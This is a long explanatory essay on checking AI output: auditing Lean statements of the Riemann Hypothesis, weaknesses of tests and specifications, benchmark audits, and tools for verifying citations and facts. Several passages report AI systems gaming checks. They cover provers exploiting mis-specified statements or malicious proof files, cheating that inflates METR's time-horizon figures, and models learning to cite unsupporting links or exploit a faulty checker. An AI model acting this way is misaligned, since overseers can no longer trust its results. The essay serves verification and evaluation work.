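In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is one half. Here `1 / 2` does mean one half, because `s.re` is a real number and Lean gives both sides of an equation the same type.

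Each condition in the formal statement needs a reason. The zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on (its trivial zeros), and the statement would be false without the condition that excludes them. Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so the author wrote `n + 1` to make the list begin at −2. Writing `-2 * n` would also have excluded s = 0, but that would have been harmless, because the zeta function equals −1/2 there.

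The first version of the definition omitted the condition `s ≠ 1`, according to Loeffler and Stoll (2025), who worked on this part of the library and describe the mistake in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but a Lean function must return something for every input, and according to Mathlib's documentation, its construction assigns a value there. If that value had been zero, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, making the formal hypothesis false. An AI prover could then have disproved the formal statement with a short, valid proof without refuting the Riemann Hypothesis itself. The assigned value is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant, so the omission made no difference.

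An extra condition can also weaken a conclusion to something already proved. If the definition included the condition `|s.im| < 1000000`, it would concern only zeros within a million units of the real axis, and computer calculations confirmed long ago that those zeros are on the critical line. The condition `s.im < 1000000`, without the bars, would not weaken the conclusion, because every zero far above the axis has a mirror image below it that the condition would still cover. An auditor who noticed only that the statement contained a limit would get one of these two cases wrong.

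### How to audit a statement

The safest definitions are those other people wrote before the proof existed, because the prover could not have shaped them to suit the proof. Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis is one example. The American Institute of Mathematics had already used it in a list of open problems in Lean, with the proof left blank. Many other problems can't yet be stated this way. Joseph Myers pointed out in Rute's discussion that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, had over 4,000 lines of supporting files meant for Mathlib but not yet in it. If a theorem uses a definition from those files, the auditor also has to check that definition.

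The auditor must then confirm that the submitted theorem is the intended one. Comparing the text of the two statements isn't enough, because a prover's file can change what the symbols mean. Niels Voss noted in the same discussion that an author could redefine addition earlier in the file, and every later theorem about sums would look normal.

Comparator, the tool mentioned in connection with the Riemann audit, deals with this by keeping trusted and untrusted code in separate files. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the auditor supplies a Challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The prover supplies a Solution file, which contains the same theorem with a proof. A third file lists the theorems to compare and the axioms the auditor permits. The auditor must be able to trust everything Challenge imports, and must not have compiled Solution beforehand,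 since compiling it could have run malicious code.

Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes an older tool for such a comparison. It looks up every theorem and definition from the trusted file in the submitted one and checks that the name, kind and type are the same. It also compares the contents of definitions, except those the auditor left unfinished for the prover to fill in. If a finished definition refers to an unfinished one, SafeVerify lets the prover rewrite both, which an auditor might not expect.

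Lean FRO avoids some of these issues in LeanEval, its public set of formal problems, by copying only the solver's proof files into a clean copy of the problem, so any edits the solver makes to the problem statement never reach the checker.

These tools are recent. Commelin was recommending Comparator for AI-generated proofs on the Lean community forum in February 2026, and Lean FRO dates its launch to that June. A copy of the instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator* says that nobody had independently tested how well it withstands malicious files, so the communities had good reason not to rely on it alone for the Riemann proof. According to the statement in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), their second tool was a comparison mode in con-leche, with a new file that imports only Mathlib and contains only the hypothesis as the reference. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that all five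 main theorems matched their reference statements.

A match proves only that the theorem and the reference are the same, and the reference could be wrong. An auditor can test the reference by asking for proofs of things that should follow from it. For a new definition of "prime", for example, the auditor can ask for proofs that 7 is prime and that 1 and 9 are not. HeadTopics reports that Sutherland tested the Riemann proof in a similar way, by checking whether it also yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

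Jeffrey Lagarias found an equivalent that contains no complex numbers. It is the claim that for every whole number *n* from 1 upwards,

σ(*n*) ≤ H*ₙ* + exp(H*ₙ*) log(H*ₙ*),

where σ(*n*) is the sum of the divisors of *n*, and H*ₙ* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. For *n* = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side about 28.32. LeanEval's *Lagarias criterion is equivalent to RH* asks for a proof that this inequality holds for all *n* exactly when Mathlib's Riemann Hypothesis is true. Such a proof would be strong evidence that the library's definition is right. If a slip had made the definition trivially true, proving the equivalence would mean proving Lagarias's inequality outright, which is as hard as the original problem.

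For a theorem that already has a proof, the auditor mainly has to worry that the formal statement is weaker than intended. A stronger statement does no harm, because it implies the intended one. Deriving known consequences from the statement is a good test for weakness, but it can miss a gap if none of the chosen consequences depends on the missing part.

Specialists therefore still need to read the statement and every definition it uses, until they reach definitions they already trust. This is much less work than reading the proof, but it requires knowing both Lean and the subject. According to the communities' statement, experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted Mathlib's formulation of the Riemann Hypothesis. Minor lemmas in preprints rarely get that attention. Timothy Chow argued in Rute's discussion that an average referee would find it very hard to tell whether a Lean theorem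 matches the lemma in the paper, even with a cooperative author, and suggested working on famous problems first.

### Problems that lost something in translation

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and people now give formal versions of them to AI provers. Problem 124 is to determine whether, for suitable sets of bases such as 3, 4 and 7, every large enough whole number can be written as a sum with one term for each base. Each term must be zero or a sum of distinct powers of its base. The difficulty depends on whether these powers may include 1, the zeroth power of every base.

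In late 2025 Alexeev gave the problem to Harmonic's prover Aristotle, which found a short Lean proof of the version that allows 1. The proof doesn't settle the harder question that Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li asked in 1996, which excludes 1. Erdős's own later wording had left unclear whether 1 was allowed, so this wasn't a simple translation error. Comparing the Lean theorem with that wording would not have revealed the problem, because somebody had to know the 1996 paper. The dispute over the outside force in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem is similar.

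Automatic translation adds errors. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux et al., 2025) found that the best methods correctly translated up to 45.1 percent of undergraduate-level statements. These methods did worse on research mathematics when the models lacked the surrounding definitions.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that the formal and informal versions differed for more than half of the problems in a popular benchmark of competition problems. It also tested having one model translate each problem and another prove the result. The best combination got about 36 percent of the problems right, compared with the roughly 67 percent implied by the accuracies developers had reported (97 percent for translation and 69 percent for proving). Correcting the benchmark raised the result to 70 percent, so much of the shortfall came from the benchmark's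 own statements.

Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones probably translate better. But checking that a translation is faithful is still harder than checking a proof, because no program has access to what the author meant. A second model can translate the Lean statement back into English for comparison, though it may miss the same detail as the first.

### Tests and specifications for code

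Programmers usually check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected outputs. Suppose a program should sort a list of numbers, and the only test is that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. A program that returns 1, 2, 3 for every input would pass. More tests would catch this program, but no finite set of tests covers every list.

Generating inputs at random reaches more cases, but Yu and colleagues prove that this has limits too. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, some kinds of input can be quickly checked for validity, but no efficient generator can produce all the valid ones.

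A formal specification covers every input, because it states a property that the output must always have, and a proof can then establish that the program has it. The specification can be wrong in the same ways as a theorem. Sorting looks easy to specify, but the first two attempts in this table would accept a useless program:

| Specification | A program that meets it | Output for 2, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
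| The output is in increasing order, with repeats allowed | Returns an empty list every time | Nothing |
| The output is also made up of the same values as the input | Sorts the list but drops repeats | 1, 2 |
| Each value also appears as often as in the input | Only a program that sorts correctly | 1, 2, 2 |

Even the third version doesn't limit how long the program can take, so a program that needs a century to sort a thousand numbers could still be proved correct. A program that never finishes can also satisfy some specifications, since it never returns a wrong output. This is part of the reason SafeVerify rejects functions marked as possibly non-terminating.

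One ordinary test would expose the flaw in either of the first two specifications. A programmer who runs the proved program on 2, 1, 2 will see at once that something is missing. Tests are therefore useful even for formally proved code, because they check the specification.

Tests can also reject correct programs. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark, a model must fix a reported problem in a real software project, and the project's tests determine whether it succeeded. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. The audited problems made up 27.6 percent of the benchmark, so at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark has this flaw. The true share could be higher, because the audit left out the problems that models usually pass. Those are also the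 problems where an auditor would look for tests that accept wrong solutions.

OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, in 2026 and found about 30 percent of its tasks broken. If every broken task rejected all correct solutions, a model that solved every task correctly would score about 70 percent. A model would then be able to score higher only by writing code to suit the faulty tests.

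A test that accepts the wrong thing can have a much larger effect. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours, if cheating counted as failure, to more than 270 hours, about 24 times as long, if every pass counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust. Choosing between them requires someone to judge which passes were genuine, because the test records only that the model passed.

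## Checking the citations an answer comes with

A checker can use a citation to find the evidence for a claim that a proof assistant can't confirm, such as a birth year or the result of a medical study. A citation is the closest thing such a claim has to a certificate. The checker can follow it in minutes, while repeating a study may take years. But it is weaker than a certificate, because the checker still has to trust the source.

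Suppose the research finding cited in the sample reply at the beginning is that napping cuts the risk of heart disease by a third. The assistant cites a 2019 article in a cardiology journal, links to it, and quotes the words "a 34 percent lower rate". (This example is fictional.) A reader can make five checks. It makes sense to start with the quickest, because a reader who finds that the article doesn't exist can skip the rest. The times in this table are rough estimates for someone used to reading medical papers.

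| Check | What it involves here | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Searching for the title | Under 1 minute | One database lookup |
| It is the source described | Comparing authors, year, journal and identifier with the publisher's page | 1–2 minutes | The same lookup |
| The quotation is in it | Searching the full text for "34 percent lower" | 1–3 minutes, if the text is free to read | A text search, with no model call |
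| The passage supports the claim | Reading the sentence, the results behind it and the description of the participants | 5–15 minutes | One or two model calls |
| The source is reliable and current | Looking for retractions and later studies, and judging the method | 20 minutes to several hours | Ten or more model calls, with web searches |

In about five minutes, a reader can confirm that the article exists, its details match and the quotation is genuine, but not that the article supports the claim about napping.

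### Finding the source

A program that checks references extracts them from the document, searches for each title in databases such as Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and passes any title without a match to a web search or a person. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) count two titles as a match if the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other is at most 10% of the length of the longer title (a similarity of at least 0.9). A 60-character title can therefore have six wrong characters and still match.

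In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report that these lookups cost about four cents per paper in one large scan, or about a tenth of a cent per reference if a paper has 40. Keeping false alarms down is harder than keeping the cost low. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five free tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had problems such as invented titles or wrong authors.

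| Tool | Bad references missed (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

Almost a third of the references in this test were bad, but the share was usually below 1 percent in the conference papers that Russinovich and colleagues scanned. If ten of 1,000 references were bad, RefChecker, at the error rates in the table, would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 500 sound references, so only about one flag in fifty would be right. These rates are rough because the test used just three documents, but a person clearly has to check each flagged reference before accusing anyone. General-purpose models can also flag many sound references. In a test reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.2 caught many forgeries but flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations.

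Many false alarms come from software that misreads a PDF. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, announced that 17 percent of 5,514 references in AI survey papers were "phantoms" that led to no known work. By his own breakdown, 78.5 percent of the phantoms were real papers whose titles the software had garbled. Only 48 references, under 1 percent of the total, had no recognisable match at all. He later changed the title to *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

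Several flags in one paper are much better evidence of an invented reference than a single flag. Sakai and colleagues checked flagged papers by hand and confirmed an invented reference in about 5 percent of those with one flag and 77 percent of those with four or more.

Even when the title is real, the other details of a reference may be wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found a reference that had a real title and the right venue but listed all the wrong authors, each of them prominent in the field. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a comparison covering 931 papers in which the DOI, an article's permanent identifier, was consistently the least accurate part of the reference.

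A checker also has to decide which differences matter. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) accepts a reference only if the title, year, venue and all the authors match. That rule rejects a sound reference to a preprint that a journal published a year later. Russinovich and colleagues ignore differences in year and venue. They count an error only if the cited work doesn't exist or has a substantially different list of authors.

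### Invented references in published papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the number of invented references without classifying each one. They looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and measured the share with no match each month. Some references failed to match even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the rise above that earlier rate. Their estimate for 2025 is 146,932 invented references in four archives, extrapolated from data that ends in August.

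Zhao and colleagues consider this a lower bound. Their method accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it, so an invented reference passes once enough authors have copied it. But the method would also count any rise in unmatched titles since 2022 that had another cause.

An audit in *The Lancet*, which Badalova and Mayr summarise, found a much lower rate for biomedical journals. One paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues put the rate in the same archive, PubMed Central, at 0.27 percent of references in August 2025. At about 51 references per paper, that is one invented reference for every seven papers. Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The *Lancet* audit covered only references with a DOI or PubMed number, and counted one as invented only if the number belonged to a different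 work and the title could not be found anywhere. Both audits show the problem growing fast, but either rate could mislead if quoted without its definition.

Reviewers and editors miss most of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of the invented references submitted to arXiv, a large preprint archive, got past its moderators. They also compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with the versions later published in journals, and 85.3 percent of the invented references remained.

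Invented references have also become more common in conference papers. Sakai and colleagues found at least one in 20 of 7,236 papers from three leading language-processing conferences in 2024, and in 275 of 10,606 papers in 2025. In 2026 the organisers of one of these conferences, ACL, rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted, after a program flagged references and experts confirmed that the cited works did not exist.

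For NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, the share of papers with invented citations again depends on what counts as invented. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses a scan by GPTZero, whose staff confirmed 100 invented citations in 53 of 4,841 papers, or about 1 percent. Russinovich and colleagues found at least two *likely* inventions in roughly one paper in twenty, but they also counted real works with badly wrong author lists.

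### Invented cases and quotations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated errors. He includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, with a few exceptions at his discretion. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, the database's page listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The database can't show how often lawyers file invented citations, because it contains only citations that a court noticed and wrote about.

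Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors that courts caught in American cases. In 53 percent the cited case did not exist, in 26 percent the filing misrepresented a real case, and in 20 percent it attributed invented words to a judge. Looking up the case names would have missed nearly half of these errors. It would probably miss a larger share of all errors, including the ones courts missed, because a court can spot a missing case far more easily than a subtly wrong summary of a real one.

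Quotations are easy to check because a text search can find them in the source, although differences in punctuation or scanning errors can hide a match. Some lawyers still skip this step. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the original decisions or misrepresented them.

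### Whether the passage supports the claim

Suppose the quoted words about napping come from this sentence: "Men over 65 who napped once or twice a week had a 34 percent lower rate of heart disease than men who never napped." The assistant's claim leaves out "once or twice a week", so it also covers people who nap for two hours every day. It extends a finding about older men to everybody. It also treats a correlation as a cause, although the men who napped may have been healthier for other reasons. All three errors are common in summaries of research, and they can occur even when the quotation is accurate, as it is here.

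A model can do this check too. A program splits the text into claims, pairs each claim with the source it cites, and selects the relevant passages if the source is long. It then gives the model each claim and its passages, and the model returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or not enough evidence.

Many judges also allow partial support. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its judge to choose "partial" if the source establishes only one part of a claim. The judge must keep every condition, date and denominator, and may not fill in missing premises. A result from different conditions doesn't count as a contradiction, so a study that found no benefit in young women would not contradict the finding about older men. The judge also may not use another source to justify a bad citation. If a second study had shown that napping protects everybody, the claim would be true, but the citation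 to the 2019 article would still fail.

The result depends on how an evaluator combines the verdicts. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives each pair of claim and source 1 point for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support, then averages the points. A report scores 0 if half its citations give full support and half give none, but also if every citation gives partial support. The paper therefore also reports the share with full support.

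*DeepTRACE* (2025) also measures whether an answer leaves out citations it could have given. In its worked example, four of an answer's seven citations support their statements, so citation accuracy is 4/7. There are ten pairs of statement and source in which the source supports the statement, and the answer cites four of them, so citation thoroughness is 4/10. An assistant that cited sources only for its safest statements could have high accuracy and low thoroughness, and a reader would have to check the remaining statements without citations.

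It is less clear how far to trust these judges. *FACTS & EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran et al., 2025) tested a system that finds its own evidence and judges each claim against it. Measured against human labels, the system's best F1 scores for detecting false sentences were 0.84 and 0.87 on two sets of text. F1 is high only if a system finds most of the errors and most of its flags are right. The system used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate current judges are.

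Of 30 wrong verdicts it gave, 16 came from failing to retrieve the right evidence, eight from splitting the text into claims badly, and only six from misjudging the evidence. A judge that starts from a citation doesn't have to search the web, but it can still receive the wrong passage. If the napping article mentions the age limit only in its methods section, a judge that sees only the abstract can't detect the change of population.

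Newer models can disagree substantially about the same citations. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) had three models answer open questions in biomedicine and collected 4,649 citations whose identifiers led to real records. One judge model found that 37.4 percent fully supported the claim, 46.7 percent supported part of it and 15.9 percent did not support it. A second judge model put the unsupported share at 10.6 percent.

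Even on the lower figure, about one working citation in ten led to the wrong paper. A reader who checked only that all 4,649 links opened would have found nothing wrong. DeepSeek-V4 supplied 3,342 of the citations, so the overall figures mostly describe that one model. The audit also found no detectable connection between having a wrong citation and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded, so a reader can't use the general quality of an answer to guess whether its citations are correct.

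### Why models cite sources that don't support them

Language models learn from many documents in which citations follow claims, and they can reproduce the form of a citation without having a source. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that legal citations always have the same format, which makes them easy to fake from a template. The same is true of a DOI, which is a prefix, a slash and a string of characters. Sakai and colleagues found a reference that combined an invented title, "AI for language learning", with a working link to an unrelated paper about a language model called Canine.

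Giving the model a search engine mostly stops it from inventing links, because it can copy addresses from the results. But it may still write a claim from what it learned in training and cite whichever search result is closest in topic. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering.

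Sometimes even the topic is wrong. *BizSage* (2026) audited twenty outputs from each of several research systems and found that about 40 percent of one system's valid citations came from unrelated fields. (The paper was promoting a competing system, so an independent audit would be more convincing.)

Training can encourage models to cite pages that don't support their claims. If a developer rewards answers for including working links, a link to an irrelevant page earns the same reward as a link to one that proves the claim. Human raters have the same effect if they prefer answers with citations but don't open them. Similarly, a model in Gupta and Joshi's experiments learned to use whatever its checker wrongly accepted. Rewarding citations only when the cited passage supports the claim would remove this problem, but each check would then take a model call or several minutes of an expert's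 time.

### Whether the source is reliable and current

A source can support a claim and still be wrong or out of date. Charlotin's database has a category for filings that rely on overturned decisions. The case exists and the quotation may be exact, but the decision is no longer the law. For the same reason, a reader of the napping article should look for a retraction notice on the journal's website and for larger or better-controlled studies published since 2019.

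An authoritative source may itself contain invented material. The Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) describes a dispute in which one lawyer cited two cases that an AI system had made up. The opposing firm copied them into its filings and into a draft order, which the judge signed. In October 2026 an American appeals court removed a federal judge from a lawsuit because of an order that cited a nonexistent decision and quoted invented legislation. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law clerk had used a generative AI tool.

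Counting sources doesn't solve this if they depend on each other. Boonsanong and colleagues' system gives every piece of evidence equal weight, so three blogs that repeat one article count three times unless the user excludes blogs. A reader who finds five more articles saying that naps protect the heart still has to check whether they report new data or only cite the 2019 study.

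## Searching for evidence when the answer gives none

When an answer cites no sources, the checker has to find the evidence. Suppose an assistant writes two sentences about a fictional artist: "The painter Anna Holm was born in Bergen in 1871. She moved to Copenhagen at 19 and became the finest portraitist of her generation." A person could search for Holm's name and read the first few results in several minutes, but a page of text may contain dozens of such claims. Researchers have therefore built programs that use a language model and a search engine to do this work.

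Most of these programs follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the text into single claims. Holm's birthplace and birth year become separate claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. "She moved to Copenhagen at 19" becomes "The painter Anna Holm moved to Copenhagen at 19."
3. Choose the claims worth checking. "The finest portraitist of her generation" is an opinion, so the program drops it.
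4. Search for evidence, for example with the query "Anna Holm painter Bergen born".
5. Judge whether the results support the claim, as a model does when it checks a citation.
6. Combine the verdicts into a score for the whole answer, usually the share of claims with support.

In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count up to 13 model and search calls for one claim in SAFE, a system from 2024. For Holm's birth year, SAFE would call the model once to rewrite the claim, once to check its relevance, five times to write search queries and once for the verdict. It would also run five searches. The total excludes the call that split the sentence.

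*FASTFACT* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the model calls and searches needed to check a whole answer. For an answer with *N* sentences and *M* claims, SAFE needs *N* + (3 + *k*)*M* model calls and *kM* searches if it writes *k* queries per claim. The table applies these formulas to an answer with 20 sentences and 50 claims, assuming five queries per claim for SAFE and one for VeriScore and FastFact. FastFact's figures are based on the assumption that it reads the whole answer at once and settles 30 of the claims without searching.

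| System | Model calls | Web searches |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70 | 0 |
| VeriScore | 70 | 50 |
| SAFE | 420 | 250 |
| FastFact | 21 | 20 |

A program can also save money by judging many claims in one call. *DEER* (2025) tested this with GPT-5-mini and chose batches of 20. Low reasoning effort worked about as well as medium or high effort, or better, and cost much less.

### FActScore and SAFE

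*FActScore* (2023) established the method of splitting a text and checking the pieces. Its score for an answer *y* is

f(*y*) = (claims in *y* that the source supports) / (all claims in *y*).

If the source supports three of four claims about Holm, the answer scores 0.75. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the score: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. A birth year on a Wikipedia page fits these assumptions well, but many other claims don't.

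FActScore also used a narrow source, checking each biography against the person's own Wikipedia page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejected the claim because the director's name was on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

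SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, replaced the single page with Google searches and added the rewriting step. Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared both systems with their own, BAFE, on 786 claims from biographies. BAFE checks a Wikipedia page first, then runs one Google search for each claim that the page doesn't support. Three people with full internet access labelled every claim, and the study treated the majority label as correct.

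| System | Agreement with the majority vote | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

SAFE's extra searches often returned the same results, and sometimes returned irrelevant text that misled the model. The times are based on running one step at a time, so checking claims in parallel would shorten them.

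These agreement figures need a baseline. If 76 percent of the claims in a test are labeled true, a program that accepts every claim agrees with the labels 76 percent of the time and catches no errors. The labels also depend on what the annotators could read. FActScore's original annotators had to use preset Wikipedia pages, so a system's verdicts could differ from theirs because it found better evidence elsewhere.

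Agreement with human labels can't by itself establish that a system such as SAFE is "superhuman", because the comparison treats those labels as correct. Somebody has to settle the disagreements with better evidence than the system or the human labelers had. The claim also depends on which people the system beat, since a crowd worker limited to one Wikipedia page is easier to beat than a professional who can telephone a museum.

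### Searching only when the model is unsure

A simple claim, such as one naming the capital of France, rarely needs five searches to check. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lets the model decide whether to search at all. The model starts with only the claim, and either gives a verdict or writes a search query. If it writes a query, the program runs the search and asks again with the claim and all the evidence so far. Once the program reaches its search limit, the model has to answer "true" or "false" with the evidence it has.

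The program can also stop early if two consecutive queries or sets of results are nearly identical. On one set of claims, this cut search costs by about a third without hurting accuracy.

Xie and colleagues tested FIRE and SAFE on 559 claims from three collections. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the model. The costs and times per claim are the reported totals divided by 559, and the last three columns show the false acceptance rate on each collection.

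| System | Cost per claim | Time per claim | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 1.7 cents | 30 s | 23% | 40% | 40% |
| FIRE | 0.7 cents | 8 s | 29% | 46% | 33% |
| FIRE without searching | 0.3 cents | 7 s | 46% | 45% | 36% |

With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, FIRE cost about 0.06 cents per claim. Xie and colleagues report that FIRE cut the cost of model calls by an average factor of 7.6 and the cost of searches by 16.5, but those averages include comparisons with systems that cost more than SAFE. Compared with SAFE alone, FIRE with the small model cut these costs by factors of about 3 and 15.

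On two of the three collections, FIRE did about as well without the search engine. Xie and colleagues suggest that those claims are mostly common knowledge, which the model had already learned. The collections have only 42 to 85 false claims each, so small differences between the rows mean little. But on FacTool-QA, which seems to contain rarer facts, FIRE accepted far more false claims without searching. An obscure painter's birth year is more like the facts in FacTool-QA.

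On a fourth collection, with GPT-4o-mini, forcing at least one search per claim lowered the false acceptance rate from 26 to 22 percent, but it also raised the share of true claims that FIRE rejected from 16 to 19 percent and nearly doubled the cost of searching. Xie and colleagues don't consider this an improvement, though a newspaper that cares more about catching errors than about avoiding false alarms might.

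### Reading in chunks and opening the whole page

FastFact also skips some searches, but it decides which ones while it extracts the claims. It reads a chunk of many sentences, or the entire answer, and labels each claim using the model's own knowledge. It accepts a label only if it is definite and the model gave it a high enough probability. For the remaining claims, it searches the web, downloads the pages it finds and picks out the passages closest to the claim.

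Earlier systems usually read only the snippets that search engines show under each link. In Wan and colleagues' data, a snippet averaged 24 words and a full page about 7,000. Wan and colleagues give the example of a claim that the global smartphone market grew 27 percent annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore, a system designed for text that mixes verifiable and unverifiable content (*ElementCheck*, 2026), collected ten snippets with growth figures for other periods and returned "not enough evidence". FastFact found a table of annual sales and correctly rejected the claim.

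FastFact reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning. It rejected the claim because growth varied between 14 and 59 percent a year instead of holding steady at 27 percent. But "27 percent annually" usually means the compound rate, which was about 37 percent, since sales rose from 297 million to 1,424 million over five years. The claim is wrong on either reading, but the same reasoning would have rejected a correct claim of 37 percent.

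Ten annotators reviewed FastFact's output on 400 answers. They agreed with 92.9 percent of its verdicts when the only choices were supported, unsupported and irrelevant, and with 85.3 percent when the labels also separated contradicted claims from those without enough evidence. The annotators were correcting verdicts they could already see, which may have raised agreement.

FastFact's errors also partly cancel out in the overall average. Its combined score for all the answers was 0.780, close to the 0.792 from the annotators' corrections. But it scored biographies at 0.677 when the corrected score was 0.522, and a set of open-ended questions at 0.774 when the corrected score was 0.889. Someone using FastFact to compare a model's biographies with its essays could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

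FastFact cost 2 to 4 cents per answer when GPT-4o-mini checked answers written by GPT-4o. The annotators needed 15 to 25 minutes per answer, based on the hours Wan and colleagues give for each person, or more than an hour, based on their total.

### The best results of 2026

EAVer, from September 2026, reduces the number of searches by grouping related claims. If the model is unsure of Holm's birth year but confident of her birthplace, EAVer runs one search for both and writes a short note of the findings to use for later claims about her. Older systems look up the same person again for each claim. Zheng and colleagues found that between 24 and 67 percent of the links these systems retrieved for an answer were repeats, compared with 0.3 percent for EAVer.

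The designers trained small models to work this way on 1,447 worked examples that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after seeing the correct labels. The table gives results on Wan and colleagues' human-labelled answers, with EAVer running on Qwen3-8B. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for finding supported claims and for finding unsupported claims. The number of searches is an average over this test and one other.

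| System | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1% | 69.3 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% | 64.6 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without searching | 0 | 42.1% | 72.2 |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 |

*VeriFastScore* (2025) trained one small model to split the text and judge the claims in a single pass, using VeriScore's verdicts as examples.

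Even EAVer accepted more than a third of the claims that the annotators had marked as unsupported. Claude Opus 4.8 came close to EAVer's results without opening any web pages. The older search systems ran on GPT-4.1, and the table doesn't include a leading 2026 model with a search engine, so better results are probably possible now. SAFE and FIRE have nearly identical scores on the paper's other test, which is odd for two systems that search so differently, so their rows here deserve some caution.

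Deciding when to search remains a weak point. On the other test, EAVer's verdicts were right for 85.1 percent of the claims it had rated high-confidence, 80.4 percent of the low-confidence claims and only 67.3 percent of those in between. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low figure to familiar claims that lead to vague queries. For example, Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in 1922, so a search for "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922" finds pages with both years. Claims about obscure people are often checked more accurately because searches for their names return more specific results.

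### Claims about a dataset

If a claim summarises a dataset, the checker can query the data instead of searching the web. *CEDAR* (Jayasekara and Trummer, 2025) uses a language model to translate each claim into a database query, then runs the query and compares the result with the claimed value. It rounds the result to the precision of the claim, so a result of 3.14 confirms a claim of 3.1.

CEDAR hides the claimed value from the model while it writes the query. Otherwise the model might write a query that just returns that value, and any claim would be confirmed. The program starts with a single call to a low-cost model. If the result is implausible, for instance ten times too large, the program tries again or moves to a stronger model, and finally to an agent that can explore the data over several steps.

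Checking 392 claims, mostly from newspaper articles, with CEDAR cost $18.12, or 4.6 cents per claim. CEDAR caught 89.6 percent of the incorrect claims, but only 59.7 percent of the claims it flagged were incorrect. Checking 100 claims about Wikipedia tables cost 1.5 cents per claim. CEDAR caught 85.3 percent of the incorrect ones, and 87.9 percent of the claims it flagged were incorrect. Users can lower the cost by accepting lower accuracy.

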